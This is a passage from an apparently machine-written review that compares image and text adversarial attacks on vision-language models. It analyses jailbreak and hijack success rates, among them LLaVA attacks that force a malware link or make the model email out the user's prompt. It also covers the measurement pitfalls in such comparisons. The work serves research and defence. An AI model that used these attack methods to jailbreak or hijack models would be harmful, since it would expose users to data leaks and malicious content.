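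Fort also tested attacks separated from the output by other text, as happens when a VLM places the image before the user's question. Up to 100 tokens of separation made no visible difference. At 2,000 tokens, one vector in the smallest Pythia model still controlled about eight output tokens.

### Is a bit of text worth as much as a bit of activation?

To compare this with a text attack, Fort replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token context in the same 70-million-parameter model. At each position, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best one, without revisiting earlier choices. Forcing one output token took about 12 attack tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. Fort averages this to about 8 attack tokens per output token, compared with 1/24 of a token's vector when attacking activations.

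| Pythia-70M | Activations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of input per attacked token | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens dictated per attacked token (κ) | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits needed per output bit (χ) | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Per token, the activation attack is about 200 times as strong as the text attack. But an activation vector holds 525 times as many bits as a token, so per bit the text attack is 2.6 times as strong. Fort considers this close enough to conclude that a bit of input gives similar control either way. On this view, text attacks are weak because tokens carry so few bits, and turning input into tokens is a strong defence.

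The arithmetic is roughly right. The gap is "within a factor of 2" in the paper's introduction but 2.6 in its results. This discrepancy may come from the averaging, which appears to give the most weight to the least precise of the three text estimates. The usual weighting gives about 10 attack tokens per output token and a gap of just over 2.

The text search method and the number of bits counted per number affect the comparison more than that. A better text search than one greedy pass would need fewer tokens, which would increase text's advantage per bit. But Fort suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number, and if they used only about six, the two values of χ would be equal. "Similar" therefore means similar in order of magnitude, and the evidence comes from one very small model and random targets.

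### What gets through the encoder

Fort's attacker could set the activations to any values, but an attacker who supplies a picture can produce only the vectors that the encoder and connector can output. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaVA, the connector's matrix turns CLIP vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so the soft tokens can vary in at most a quarter of the available dimensions.

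The failed attempts to match soft tokens to an instruction's embeddings suggest that the reachable vectors also lie far from those of words. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) attributes this to the image encoder and the word embeddings coming from different models that were not trained to produce similar vectors. The connector also distorts the image vectors. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared images' nearest neighbours before and after the connector and found that they differed by 40–60%.

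Even so, *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) shows that altering the pixels of ordinary images can make four VLMs output a sentence the attacker chose. The attack succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases across five prompts.

*GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared optimising pixels with optimising the encoder's output, using two diffusion VLMs, which fill in a response in parallel over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Optimising the encoder's output mainly made the attack converge faster and had little effect on its final success rate. The encoder evidently did little to hinder the attack on these models, though both versions still had to go through the connector.

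### Optimising the embeddings directly

In the limiting case, an attacker can set the language model's input vectors freely. As *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) points out, this attacker could reproduce any text prompt by choosing the embeddings of its words. The attacker could also reproduce any image's soft tokens, since those are vectors too. The best possible attack on the embeddings should therefore do at least as well as any image or text that takes up the same number of positions.

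An attacker who can set a model's input vectors directly can make it produce long, specific passages. With one optimised vector, Kuratov and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, or 792 tokens of random words. With sixteen vectors, they got 7,168 tokens from Llama-3.2-1B. In those experiments, the model could use the earlier words of the passage to predict the next one. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed that help and still got hundreds of accurate tokens in a single forward pass from two learned vectors.

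Safety training does little to stop attacks on continuous inputs. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026), a gradient search over embeddings jailbroke the released Gemma 2 9B in 95.3% of cases. The text attack PEZ, with 60 tokens and several attempts per request, succeeded in 57.1%. The embedding attack still worked about half the time or more when it could change only 1/32 of each vector.

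The changes can also be small. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) beat a search for text suffixes on four models, while keeping every altered embedding closer to its original word than to any other. The attacker apparently needs the points between words more than distant parts of the embedding space.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that freely chosen vectors steer a model better than tokens do, but can't make it behave in every possible way. In its example, a model was trained to predict flips of coins with uniformly random biases, and no prefix made of these vectors turned it into an ideal predictor for a mixture of two particular coins.

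Embedding attacks show how vulnerable the language model is to continuous input in general, but measuring how much of that vulnerability an image can exploit requires an experiment on actual pixels. The results also don't establish whether image or text attacks are stronger, because images and text can each produce embeddings that the other can't.

### When room matters and when search does

A jailbreak often needs to force only the first few words of the model's reply, which takes very little input. Kuratov and colleagues found that the amount of input needed to force a text depends on how surprising the text is to the model, not on its length. An opening with a probability of one in a billion has 30 bits of surprise. At Fort's rate for tokens, forcing it would take about 250 bits of input, and a suffix of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary holds about 300.

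This is a rough estimate, because the rate comes from a small model without safety training. But it suggests that a good suffix of ordinary length often exists and the difficulty is finding it. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method is fast in every case. But their proof uses specially constructed transformers, and it doesn't show that real chatbots are hard to attack or that images are easy to optimise.

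Image attacks can also fail because of the search method. Wang and colleagues could not force exact outputs from LLaVA with standard projected gradient descent. They succeeded after changing the optimiser and the way it kept pixel changes within the allowed limit, even though the limit itself stayed the same.

An input's capacity matters more when the attacker wants a long, exact output. By Fort's figures for the smallest Pythia model, forcing it to output 50 random tokens would take about 400 attack tokens, or control over the activations of just two or three tokens. Capacity should also matter when one input has to produce a different output for each of many prompts. The number of prompts is n in Fort's law.

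None of this proves that image attacks must be stronger. Qi and colleagues, whose image attack reached a lower loss than their text attack, wrote that there is "no theoretical guarantee" of this and that better text optimisers might narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues have since tried to prove it using the certified radius, the distance an input can move with a guarantee that the output won't change. They derive a smaller radius for images than for text. But the proof covers only the first output token, and it compares random pixel noise with synonym swaps, whereas a real text attacker can use any tokens. A smaller certified radius also doesn't mean that a successful attack lies just beyond it.

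## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Theory doesn't settle which attack is stronger, so researchers run both on the same model and compare success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with image and text attacks, because the two differ in nearly everything an experimenter can set.

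### Objective and prompts

Bailey and colleagues optimised their text attack on the same requests and target responses as their images, because the choice of target can change the result more than the choice between image and text. When Rando and colleagues optimised images towards the single word "Sure", they jailbroke Chameleon on 13.8% of prompts. When they optimised towards a longer opening that mentioned the request, they jailbroke it on 71.3%.

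Small errors in setting up the target model can also skew a comparison. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that mishandling an invisible whitespace token could cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by 28%.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the attacker gets a new input for each request or one input for all of them. Rando and colleagues tried both. With a new input for each request, one version of their image attack succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the text attack GCG. With a single input optimised on ten requests and tested on others, which is the relevant test for a hijack, the rates were 72.5% and 50.0%.

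### Tokens, compute and tuning

Bailey and colleagues gave their text attack 32 tokens, which they describe as the number LLaVA uses for an image. LLaVA probably uses 256, because the encoder they name divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and LLaVA passes on a vector for each patch. If so, the text attack had an eighth as many positions as the image attack. Rando and colleagues didn't try to match token counts, and compared 1,024 image tokens with 20 text tokens.

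They did compare compute, and estimated that a successful image took about a third as much as a successful suffix. But they counted only the tokens that the attacker controls. The model also processes the request and the target on every pass, and GCG makes more than 500 passes per step. If the request and target add 80 tokens, the formulas given earlier imply that a text step takes about 16 times as much compute as an image step, unless the software stores and reuses some of the work.

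The ranking can also depend on when the experimenter stops each attack. GCG's default settings use 256,000 forward passes per request, though Beyer and colleagues show that it can do well with far fewer. They recommend comparing attacks at either the same attack budget or the same success rate. If both differ, the comparison usually means little unless one attack succeeds more often with a smaller budget.

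Tuning is harder to equalise, because researchers who propose a new attack have more reason to tune it than to tune its rival. In *Claudini*, automatic tuning cut one text attack's loss on unseen targets from 4.02 to 2.45. Ordinary differences in implementation also matter. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable combinations of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but was 47% without a system message.

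### Whether the input reaches the real model

An attack that works on a model researchers have modified may fail on the model people use. To get gradients through Chameleon's image tokenizer, Rando and colleagues replaced part of it with a small network. Images made using two versions of this network succeeded on 70.0% and 71.3% of prompts with the network in place, but on 0% and 47.5% with the real tokenizer. The text attack GCG doesn't depend on the network and succeeded on 63.8% of prompts, so it was stronger when the real tokenizer was used.

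Text attacks can also rely on inputs that a user couldn't submit, because even widely used implementations sometimes let the optimiser choose special tokens that can't be typed, as Beyer and colleagues found. They recommend storing the adversarial suffix as an ordinary string throughout the attack. The equivalent for an image is to save it as an ordinary file, then run it through the model's own resizing and tokenizing.

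### Counting successes

An attack that gets many tries will look stronger than one that gets a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method got 392 responses per request and was judged on the best one, while GCG got only one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with randomness set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

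The same problem would arise if an experimenter tested the image after every hundred steps but the text only at the end.

Judges are another source of error. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share α of prompts. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected success rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Two attacks that both succeed half the time can get different scores from the same judge. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the outputs from one attack, it will report a 60% success rate. If those rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for the other attack, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

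Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes confuse models into giving answers that judges mistake for successes, which would make text attacks look stronger than they are. In a study of more than five million responses, Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between two common judges varied by up to 25% depending on the attack. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by 0.24. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that leading judges were on average no better than chance on the kinds of output that attacks produce. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about a hundred outputs of each attack by hand, which seems worth the effort.

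Many tests also use too few prompts. Rando and colleagues used 80, and their best per-request results were 71.3% for images and 63.8% for text, a difference of six prompts. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of text to about 22 points in favour of images. A test would need about 300 prompts to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Bailey and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts for the attack that forces the model to output a fixed sentence, but only 100 for jailbreaks and 20 for the Eiffel Tower attack.

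### Measuring a change to text

Researchers limit image attacks with a pixel budget. The nearest equivalent for text is a limit on edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another.

Write S′ for the string S without its first character. The distance d(S, T) then follows from three rules:

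- If one string is empty, d(S, T) is the length of the other.
- If the first characters match, d(S, T) = d(S′, T′).
- Otherwise, d(S, T) = 1 + min( d(S′, T), d(S, T′), d(S′, T′) ).

The three terms in the last rule correspond to deleting the first character of S, inserting the first character of T, and replacing one with the other. To turn "lamp" into "amps", the options for the first edit are:

| First edit | Still to do | Remaining distance | Total |
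|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "l" | "amp" to "amps" | 1 | 2 |
| Replace "l" with "a" | "amp" to "mps" | 2 | 3 |
| Insert "a" | "lamp" to "mps" | 3 | 4 |

The smallest total is 2, so the distance is 2. Comparing the words letter by letter would have given 4, because every position differs.

Edit distance can measure how much the attacker changed the input or how close the model's output came to the target string. Bailey and colleagues used it the second way for their text attack. The two numbers are unrelated. An attacker might add a hundred characters and get the target exactly, or change one character and get output nothing like the target.

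Several groups have limited text attacks by input edit distance, mostly against classifiers. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that repeatedly makes the most damaging single-character change it can find. It fooled a classifier of news articles 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. On the defense side, *RS-Del* (2023) and *CERT-ED* (2024) certify that a classifier's answer won't change under any edits within a given distance. That distance can be very small. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) could certify correct answers for 38.8% of news articles against one edit and 13.9% against two.

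A jailbreak suffix is far outside these limits. Appending 100 characters to a request gives an edit distance of 100. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string, which allows comparisons between short and long texts. For a 60-character request, the similarity score would be 1 − 100/160, or 0.375, where 1 means identical.

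### Pixels and characters have no common unit

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP under both kinds of budget. CLIP has a text encoder as well as the image encoder that LLaVA uses. Its accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 76.4% to zero with a pixel budget of 2/255. Its accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 74.4% to 44.7% with a budget of one character, and to nearly zero with four.

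The photographs came in 1,000 categories and the articles in four, so the tasks weren't equally easy to disrupt. The results therefore don't show that a pixel change of 2/255 is as strong an attack as changing about four characters. The comparison would also change with the model. After training that made both encoders more robust, accuracy under the original budgets was 46.0% for photographs and 63.2% for articles. The attacks on CLIP also only had to cause a wrong answer, while a jailbreak or hijack has to produce a particular kind of output.

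Counting the attacker's options gives a common unit for text and image attacks, but not a useful one. A single-character edit to a 20-character request can produce fewer than 4,000 different texts, or about 12 bits. The smallest pixel budget, 1/255, allows up to about 239,000 bits in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Matching the two would mean restricting the image attacker's changes to seven or eight of the image's colour values.

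One could also measure both changes after the model has turned its input into vectors. The ERP distance, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher use in their proofs, extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the size of their difference to the distance, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's size. The ERP distance could in principle apply to both soft tokens and word embeddings. However, it would measure how much the input changed for the model, which may have little to do with what a person notices.

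Some work on multimodal attacks avoids the problem by limiting the size of changes to the text's embeddings. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a vector δ to the prompt's embedding and requires ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, much like a pixel budget. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) also altered embeddings, partly because it was unclear how to edit words without changing their meaning. But nobody can type an altered embedding, so results like these don't show how strong text attacks are. *VLATTACK* (2023) keeps real words and sets separate budgets for image and text.

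### Other ways to limit an attack

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is. If a language model gives each token a probability of 1/100 on average (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 100. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to compare text attacks on equal terms in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They calculated it from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text and set a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. They also recorded the total compute of each attack.

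Most of GCG's usual suffixes exceeded the perplexity limit. But when the researchers changed GCG to consider only replacements within the limit, its average success across ten models fell only from 28% to 24%. Experimenters who impose a limit should therefore let each attack optimise under it, instead of discarding finished inputs that break it. A perplexity limit is hard to apply to images, because a model like LLaVA assigns no probabilities to image tokens.

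A limit on how much a text's meaning may change suits attacks that try to make a classifier err, because the altered text should still deserve its original label. Limiting the number of edits is different, since an attack can make more edits and still preserve more of the meaning. In the Charmer experiments, the GBDA attack changed about 18 characters per article and scored 0.93 for similarity of meaning to the original, while DeepWordBug changed about 12 and scored 0.78. A single edit can also change the meaning by turning one word into another. For jailbreaks, a limit on changes in meaning hardly restricts the attacker, who leaves the harmful request intact and adds to it.

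For a hijack, the most relevant measure is probably whether people notice the attack. Researchers could show both kinds of input to ordinary users and record how often they suspect tampering. A limit on pixel changes is only a rough substitute for this test, and a text suffix has no comparable limit unless the experimenter adds one.

Papers often compare images whose pixels can be changed only within a set limit with text that can be anything. Bailey and colleagues did this, although they also tested images with no limit. The limit puts the image attack at a disadvantage, so if it still wins, that is good evidence that image attacks are stronger. If it loses, the limit could be the reason. In a jailbreak, neither input has to look normal, so the fairer comparison is between unrestricted images and unrestricted text.

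### Which comparison answers which question

No single experiment can hold everything equal, so what to match depends on what the experimenter wants to know. For example, if both attacks use the same number of tokens and the same compute, the text attack gets far fewer steps.

| What is equal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Does an image give more control per position than text? | Real attackers rarely face this limit |
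| Compute | Which attack gets further on the same hardware? | The ranking may change with the budget |
| Nothing, but each attack is at its best | Which attack should a developer worry about more? | A better optimiser may appear later |
| How often people notice | Which attack suits a hijacker? | It requires tests with people |

Whichever they choose, experimenters should be able to answer yes to these questions:

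1. Do both attacks pursue the same goal on the same requests, with a target that suits each?
2. Does each attack get one input per request, or does each get one input for all?
3. Does the paper report tokens and total compute for both, including the tokens they share?
4. Did both attacks get the same number of tuning runs, on prompts kept separate from the test?
5. Did the final image go through the real image pipeline, and the final text through the real tokenizer as a typed string?
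6. Did both attacks get the same number of tries, and did people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each?
7. Are there enough test prompts to distinguish the gap from chance?
8. If the image has a size limit, does the text have one that serves the same purpose?

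## The LLaVA experiment that found images stronger

Bailey and colleagues released their experiment in 2023 and presented it the next year at ICML, a machine learning conference. They compared it with six other studies of attacks on vision-language models, none of which had run text attacks for more than one goal.

The target was a version of LLaVA built on the language model Llama-2-13B-Chat. The researchers chose it partly because Llama 2 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a jailbreak had to overcome some safety training.

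### Three goals, each with its own test

Bailey and colleagues tested image attacks and GCG, a text attack, on the same three goals. The specific string attack had to make LLaVA answer every prompt with one fixed sentence that sends the user to malware.com. The leak context attack had to make it write a command that emails the user's prompt to the attacker. The jailbreak had to make it carry out harmful requests. All the attacks were universal, meaning that each image or text string was designed to work across many prompts.

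| Attack | Source of prompts | Test prompts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific string | Alpaca instructions | 1,000 | The output is exactly the target sentence |
| Leak context | Alpaca instructions | 1,000 | The output is a valid email command with the user's prompt in its body |
| Jailbreak | AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 100 | A person judges that the model made a reasonable effort to comply |

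The leak context rule allows extra words in the body of the email, so an output that put "Assistant:" before the user's prompt passed. An output with a slightly wrong command name failed because the assistant's software would not have run the command.

For the specific string attack, the researchers trained each image for up to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They saved versions along the way, chose the one that did best on separate validation prompts, and tested it. They used 100 validation prompts for the specific string attack and only 25 for the jailbreak, where GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

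For the text attack, the researchers used GCG to learn 32 tokens and added them to the end of every prompt. They left LLaVA's image input empty, tried several settings and reported the best result.

### What the images and the text achieved

| Attack | Specific string | Leak context | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
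| Image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, ε = 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Text (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

With budgets from 8/255 to 32/255, the images beat GCG at all three goals. At 4/255, they still did much better than GCG on the two hijacks but worse on jailbreaks. With the two smallest budgets, they hardly worked. Their jailbreak rates of 8% and 10% are too close to the unmodified picture's 4% to be good evidence of an effect on only 100 prompts.

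The image attack's lead on the hijacks is far too large to be chance. With 1,000 test prompts, GCG's 13.5% success rate has a margin of error of about 2 points. If GCG's true success rate on leaks were above 0.3%, it would probably have produced at least one.

Large enough patches also worked. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a fixed position, covering 7% of the picture, made the model output the chosen sentence 95% of the time but leak the user's prompt only 4% of the time. At 100 by 100 pixels, the rates were 100% and 92%. Patches that could appear anywhere in the picture had to be much larger. One that covered 51% of the picture forced the sentence 98% of the time but never leaked the prompt. Making the model copy what the user wrote is evidently harder than making it output a fixed sentence.

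The text that emerged in the moving patches included "malware", "guide" and "download", all words from the target sentence. The model may therefore have been reading some of its instructions, which would make these patches partly typographic attacks.

For the Eiffel Tower attack, Bailey and colleagues tested images on 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands. The unrestricted image succeeded on 85% of them. It made LLaVA say that the Tiber runs beside the tower, so the model did more than repeat the false claim. Success fell to 70% when pixel changes were limited to 64/255, to 40% at 32/255 and to 5% at 8/255. This attack needs much more visible changes to the image than making the model output a fixed sentence.

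They didn't run GCG on this task, but they did test the written instruction that the image was imitating. It succeeded on every question, so text beat the image in the only test that included ordinary written text. The other tests had no such baseline. For example, they didn't check whether LLaVA would repeat the malware.com sentence if the prompt told it to. The finding that images are stronger therefore holds only against optimised suffixes, not against everything an attacker can type.

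### How close the text attack came

GCG's 13.5% success rate on the specific string attack understates how close its outputs came to the target. Bailey and colleagues also measured the edit distance between each output and the 58-character target sentence, and the average was 11.82. Exact matches have a distance of zero, so the failed outputs must have been about 14 characters off on average (11.82 / 0.865).

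Most of GCG's outputs contained the whole target sentence followed by some wrong tokens, so a typical failure may still have included the attacker's full sentence and its link.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target sentence exactly, although extra words after the sentence don't break the link in it. If they had counted every output that contained the sentence, GCG's success rate would have been above 50%. The images would still have been more successful, but their lead would have been less than 50 percentage points instead of about 86.

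In the leak context attack, by contrast, GCG's 0% looks like a real failure. Bailey and colleagues report that the outputs often contained correct pieces, such as the name of the command, but didn't fill in the rest properly and then ran on. GCG's average distance was 93.69, while the fixed part of the command has only about 58 characters, counting the placeholder for the attacker's address. That distance alone wouldn't show a failure, because a perfect command followed by 94 extra characters would give roughly the same distance as a completely wrong answer.

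The paper gives no edit distances for images. This matters little where images produced an exact match 99% or 100% of the time, but it does matter where they scored 0%. The specific string attack's success rate drops from 94% at 4/255 to 0% at 2/255, and some of those failed outputs may also have been near misses.

LLaVA's tendency to run on under GCG's suffixes may also have affected the jailbreak results. LLaVA less often agreed to a request and then stopped when attacked with GCG's suffixes than with over-trained images. Both patterns would appear if the images had been trained to force the token that ends an answer and the suffixes had not. That difference would have lowered GCG's exact-match score but raised its jailbreak score, because a jailbroken model has to continue past its opening to answer the request. This is a guess, since Bailey and colleagues don't say whether GCG's targets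 included the end token.

### How large the jailbreak gap really is

The jailbreak results rest on 100 prompts. If each score is treated as an independent sample, the differences have these margins:

| Image | Image's score minus GCG's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 or 16/255 | +10 points | +1 to +19 |
| ε = 32/255 | +8 points | −2 to +18 |
| ε = 4/255 | −6 points | −17 to +5 |
| No limit | −18 points | −30 to −6 |

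The best images probably beat GCG, but only narrowly. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between 92% and 82%. The best images were also the top two of seven image results, and picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good they are. Both attacks faced the same 100 requests, so a request-by-request comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

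The intervals leave out a second source of noise. The leak context attack scored 80% at 4/255 but only 73% at 8/255. The larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does, so it can't have caused the drop. With 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts is also unlikely to account for a 7-point difference. The difference probably comes from training. If so, one training run can fall short of the best possible result by about as much as the whole jailbreak gap.

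Success rates sometimes vary little between runs. Bailey and colleagues repeated the leak context attack at 32/255 on five random photographs, each with different wording around the user's prompt. The average success rate was 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Several runs of each jailbreak attack would have shown whether a 10-point difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

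The two attacks also had different starting conditions. The 4% baseline is for harmful requests accompanied by a picture of the Eiffel Tower, while GCG ran with no picture. Bailey and colleagues suspect the baseline is above zero because LLaVA's visual training undid some of Llama 2's safety training. They don't report how often LLaVA complied with no picture and no suffix, so it is unclear how much of the 82% is due to GCG.

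### Why the unrestricted image did worse

In the fairer comparison for a jailbreak, with no limit on either input, text attacks outperform image attacks by 82% to 64%, but this does not establish that text is stronger.

Let X be the set of all images and X(ε) the set of images within the pixel budget. X(ε) is part of X, so

min L(x) over X ≤ min L(x) over X(ε)

An unrestricted attacker could also use the 8/255 image that scored 92%. The best unrestricted image must therefore do at least as well as the best restricted one, in both loss and success rate. The 64% is only the result of one training run.

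Bailey and colleagues blame overfitting. With no limit on the pixels, the optimiser can match the target opening so well that the model gives the opening and nothing else. A pixel budget makes a perfect match harder, which seems to have helped here. Choosing the best version on validation prompts should have caught the problem, but with only 25 prompts, each one changes the score by 4 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 may have counted some replies that agreed to the request without answering it.

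Later work supports the idea that the training target matters this much. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) trained some universal images towards the single reply "Sure, here it is" and others towards a reply drawn at random from a list of agreeable phrases. They tested both kinds of image and a GCG suffix on harmful requests, and used the classifier Llama Guard to decide which answers were unsafe.

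| Model | Image, one fixed reply | Image, varied replies | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 20.5% | 93.4% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 48.3% | 65.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 48.3% | 72.9% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.2% | 87.3% | 33.2% |

Training the image towards varied replies instead of a fixed one more than quadrupled its success rate on Phi. This changed the ranking, since the suffix beat the image trained towards the fixed reply but lost badly to the one trained towards varied replies. An image trained towards the fixed reply on Phi, Llama and LLaVA together scored 83.3% on Phi, against 20.5% for the image trained on Phi alone. The search on Phi alone could have found the joint image too, so its low score must also come from how the image was trained.

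The match with the 2023 anomaly is imperfect because Bailey and colleagues' targets already changed with each request. The table is also weak evidence about text attacks, because the suffix appears to have been ready-made and not optimised on any of these four models, while the images were optimised using gradients from the models they attacked.

In the LLaVA experiment, restricted images reached roughly 90%, so the best estimate for unrestricted images is at least that high. GCG's 82% is likewise only what one search found, and a better text suffix may well exist.

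### What is missing about the text attack

For image jailbreaks, Bailey and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.03, 0.3 and 1.0, and for the other image attacks they list one rate for each kind of constraint. For GCG they say only that they tried a range of settings. They don't give the number of steps, candidates per step or prompts on which they tested each candidate. Their published code doesn't supply these details either, since its instructions explain how to train images, describe the jailbreak configurations as "coming soon" and don't mention GCG.

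These settings matter more than usual for a universal hijack because GCG has to test every candidate suffix on every prompt in the batch. With 52,000 training instructions, it would be easy to give GCG too few steps, or too few prompts per step, to find a suffix that works in general. A low score could therefore be the result of a small compute budget.

The images compared with the 32-token suffix may also have taken up more than 256 tokens each. The percentages that Bailey and colleagues give for patch sizes fit 224-pixel images, which take up 256 tokens, but following the code's instructions downloads a version of LLaVA for 336-pixel images, which take up 576.

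The researchers wrote in a post about the work that a text-only attack might one day do what their images did, though nobody had demonstrated one.

### Later tests on newer models

The image results have held up well. To test a defence, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, trained new attack images with Bailey and colleagues' method. Their experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5-7B. With no defence, and counting only exact matches as successes, the images made the models output a fixed string 100% of the time at every budget from 16/255 upwards. They made the models leak the user's prompt 67% of the time at 16/255 and 100% of the time at 32/255 and above. Moving patches were again less effective, never succeeding more than 48% of the time.

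Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak images succeeded 78% of the time at 16/255, 83% at 32/255, 68% at 64/255 and 97% with no limit. This time the unrestricted image did best, as we would expect if the 64% on LLaVA was an accident of training. The dip at 64/255 looks like a similar accident. They ran no text attack, so their results confirm that image attacks are strong but can't show whether they are stronger than text attacks.

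Other groups have attempted harder versions of the hijack. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes images, altered by at most 8/255, that are meant to have no effect until the user asks about a particular topic. The model should then give the attacker's message, such as a recommendation for a certain phone. The attack counts as a success only if none of that message appears in earlier turns. The targets include Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model than the 2023 LLaVA.

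Making a model change its answer is much easier than making it give a chosen one. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) optimised a universal image towards a target phrase, then used a second network to turn it into a faint pattern that could be added to ordinary photographs. Across 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, the pattern changed the answer in 66% of cases. Some trace of the target appeared in 0.76%, and the exact phrase in two cases. *VisInject* differs from the LLaVA experiment because it did not optimise the final photographs directly against the models. But if any changed answer had counted as a success, this attack would have looked like a good hijack. Bailey and colleagues' exact matching avoids that error but hides GCG's near misses.

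Adversarial images don't automatically work with new prompts either. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised images to force an exact reply, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then paired them with other questions. The table shows success rates for ordinary projected gradient descent and, in the last column, their own method.

| Model | PGD, same question | PGD, reworded question | PGD, unrelated question | *Attention Hijacking*, unrelated question |
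|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% | 52% | 24% | 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% | 34% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% | 12% | 1.6% | 66% |

An ordinary image optimised for one question was nearly useless on unrelated questions for the two newer models. The 99% that Bailey and colleagues reached on new prompts must therefore be due in large part to training on tens of thousands of instructions. Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that when an image kept working on a new question, the model attended more to the image tokens than to the text tokens while it wrote the reply. So they added a term to the loss that penalises the image unless its tokens get, on average, at least 1.5 times as much attention as the text tokens. In one test on InternVL-2.5, removing that term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%.

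They also tried the reverse, optimising an addition to the prompt that had to work across different images. Even the ordinary version forced the exact reply on 91% of unrelated questions, far above GCG's 13.5%, but the addition consisted of freely chosen embeddings, which nobody can type. This suggests that the text part of the input can support exact control, and that text attacks are weaker because they are restricted to real tokens. Neither this experiment nor the one by Zhang and colleagues searched over real tokens for the two hijacks, so neither tests GCG's results of 13.5% and 0%.

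## Three other comparisons with full access to the model

Several other groups have run image and text attacks on the same model with full access to it. They all tested jailbreaks, so their results are relevant only to the jailbreak test in the LLaVA experiment. That test had the experiment's narrowest gap, with 92% for the best images and 82% for GCG. Images led by far more in the two hijacks.

### Equal tokens on MiniGPT-4

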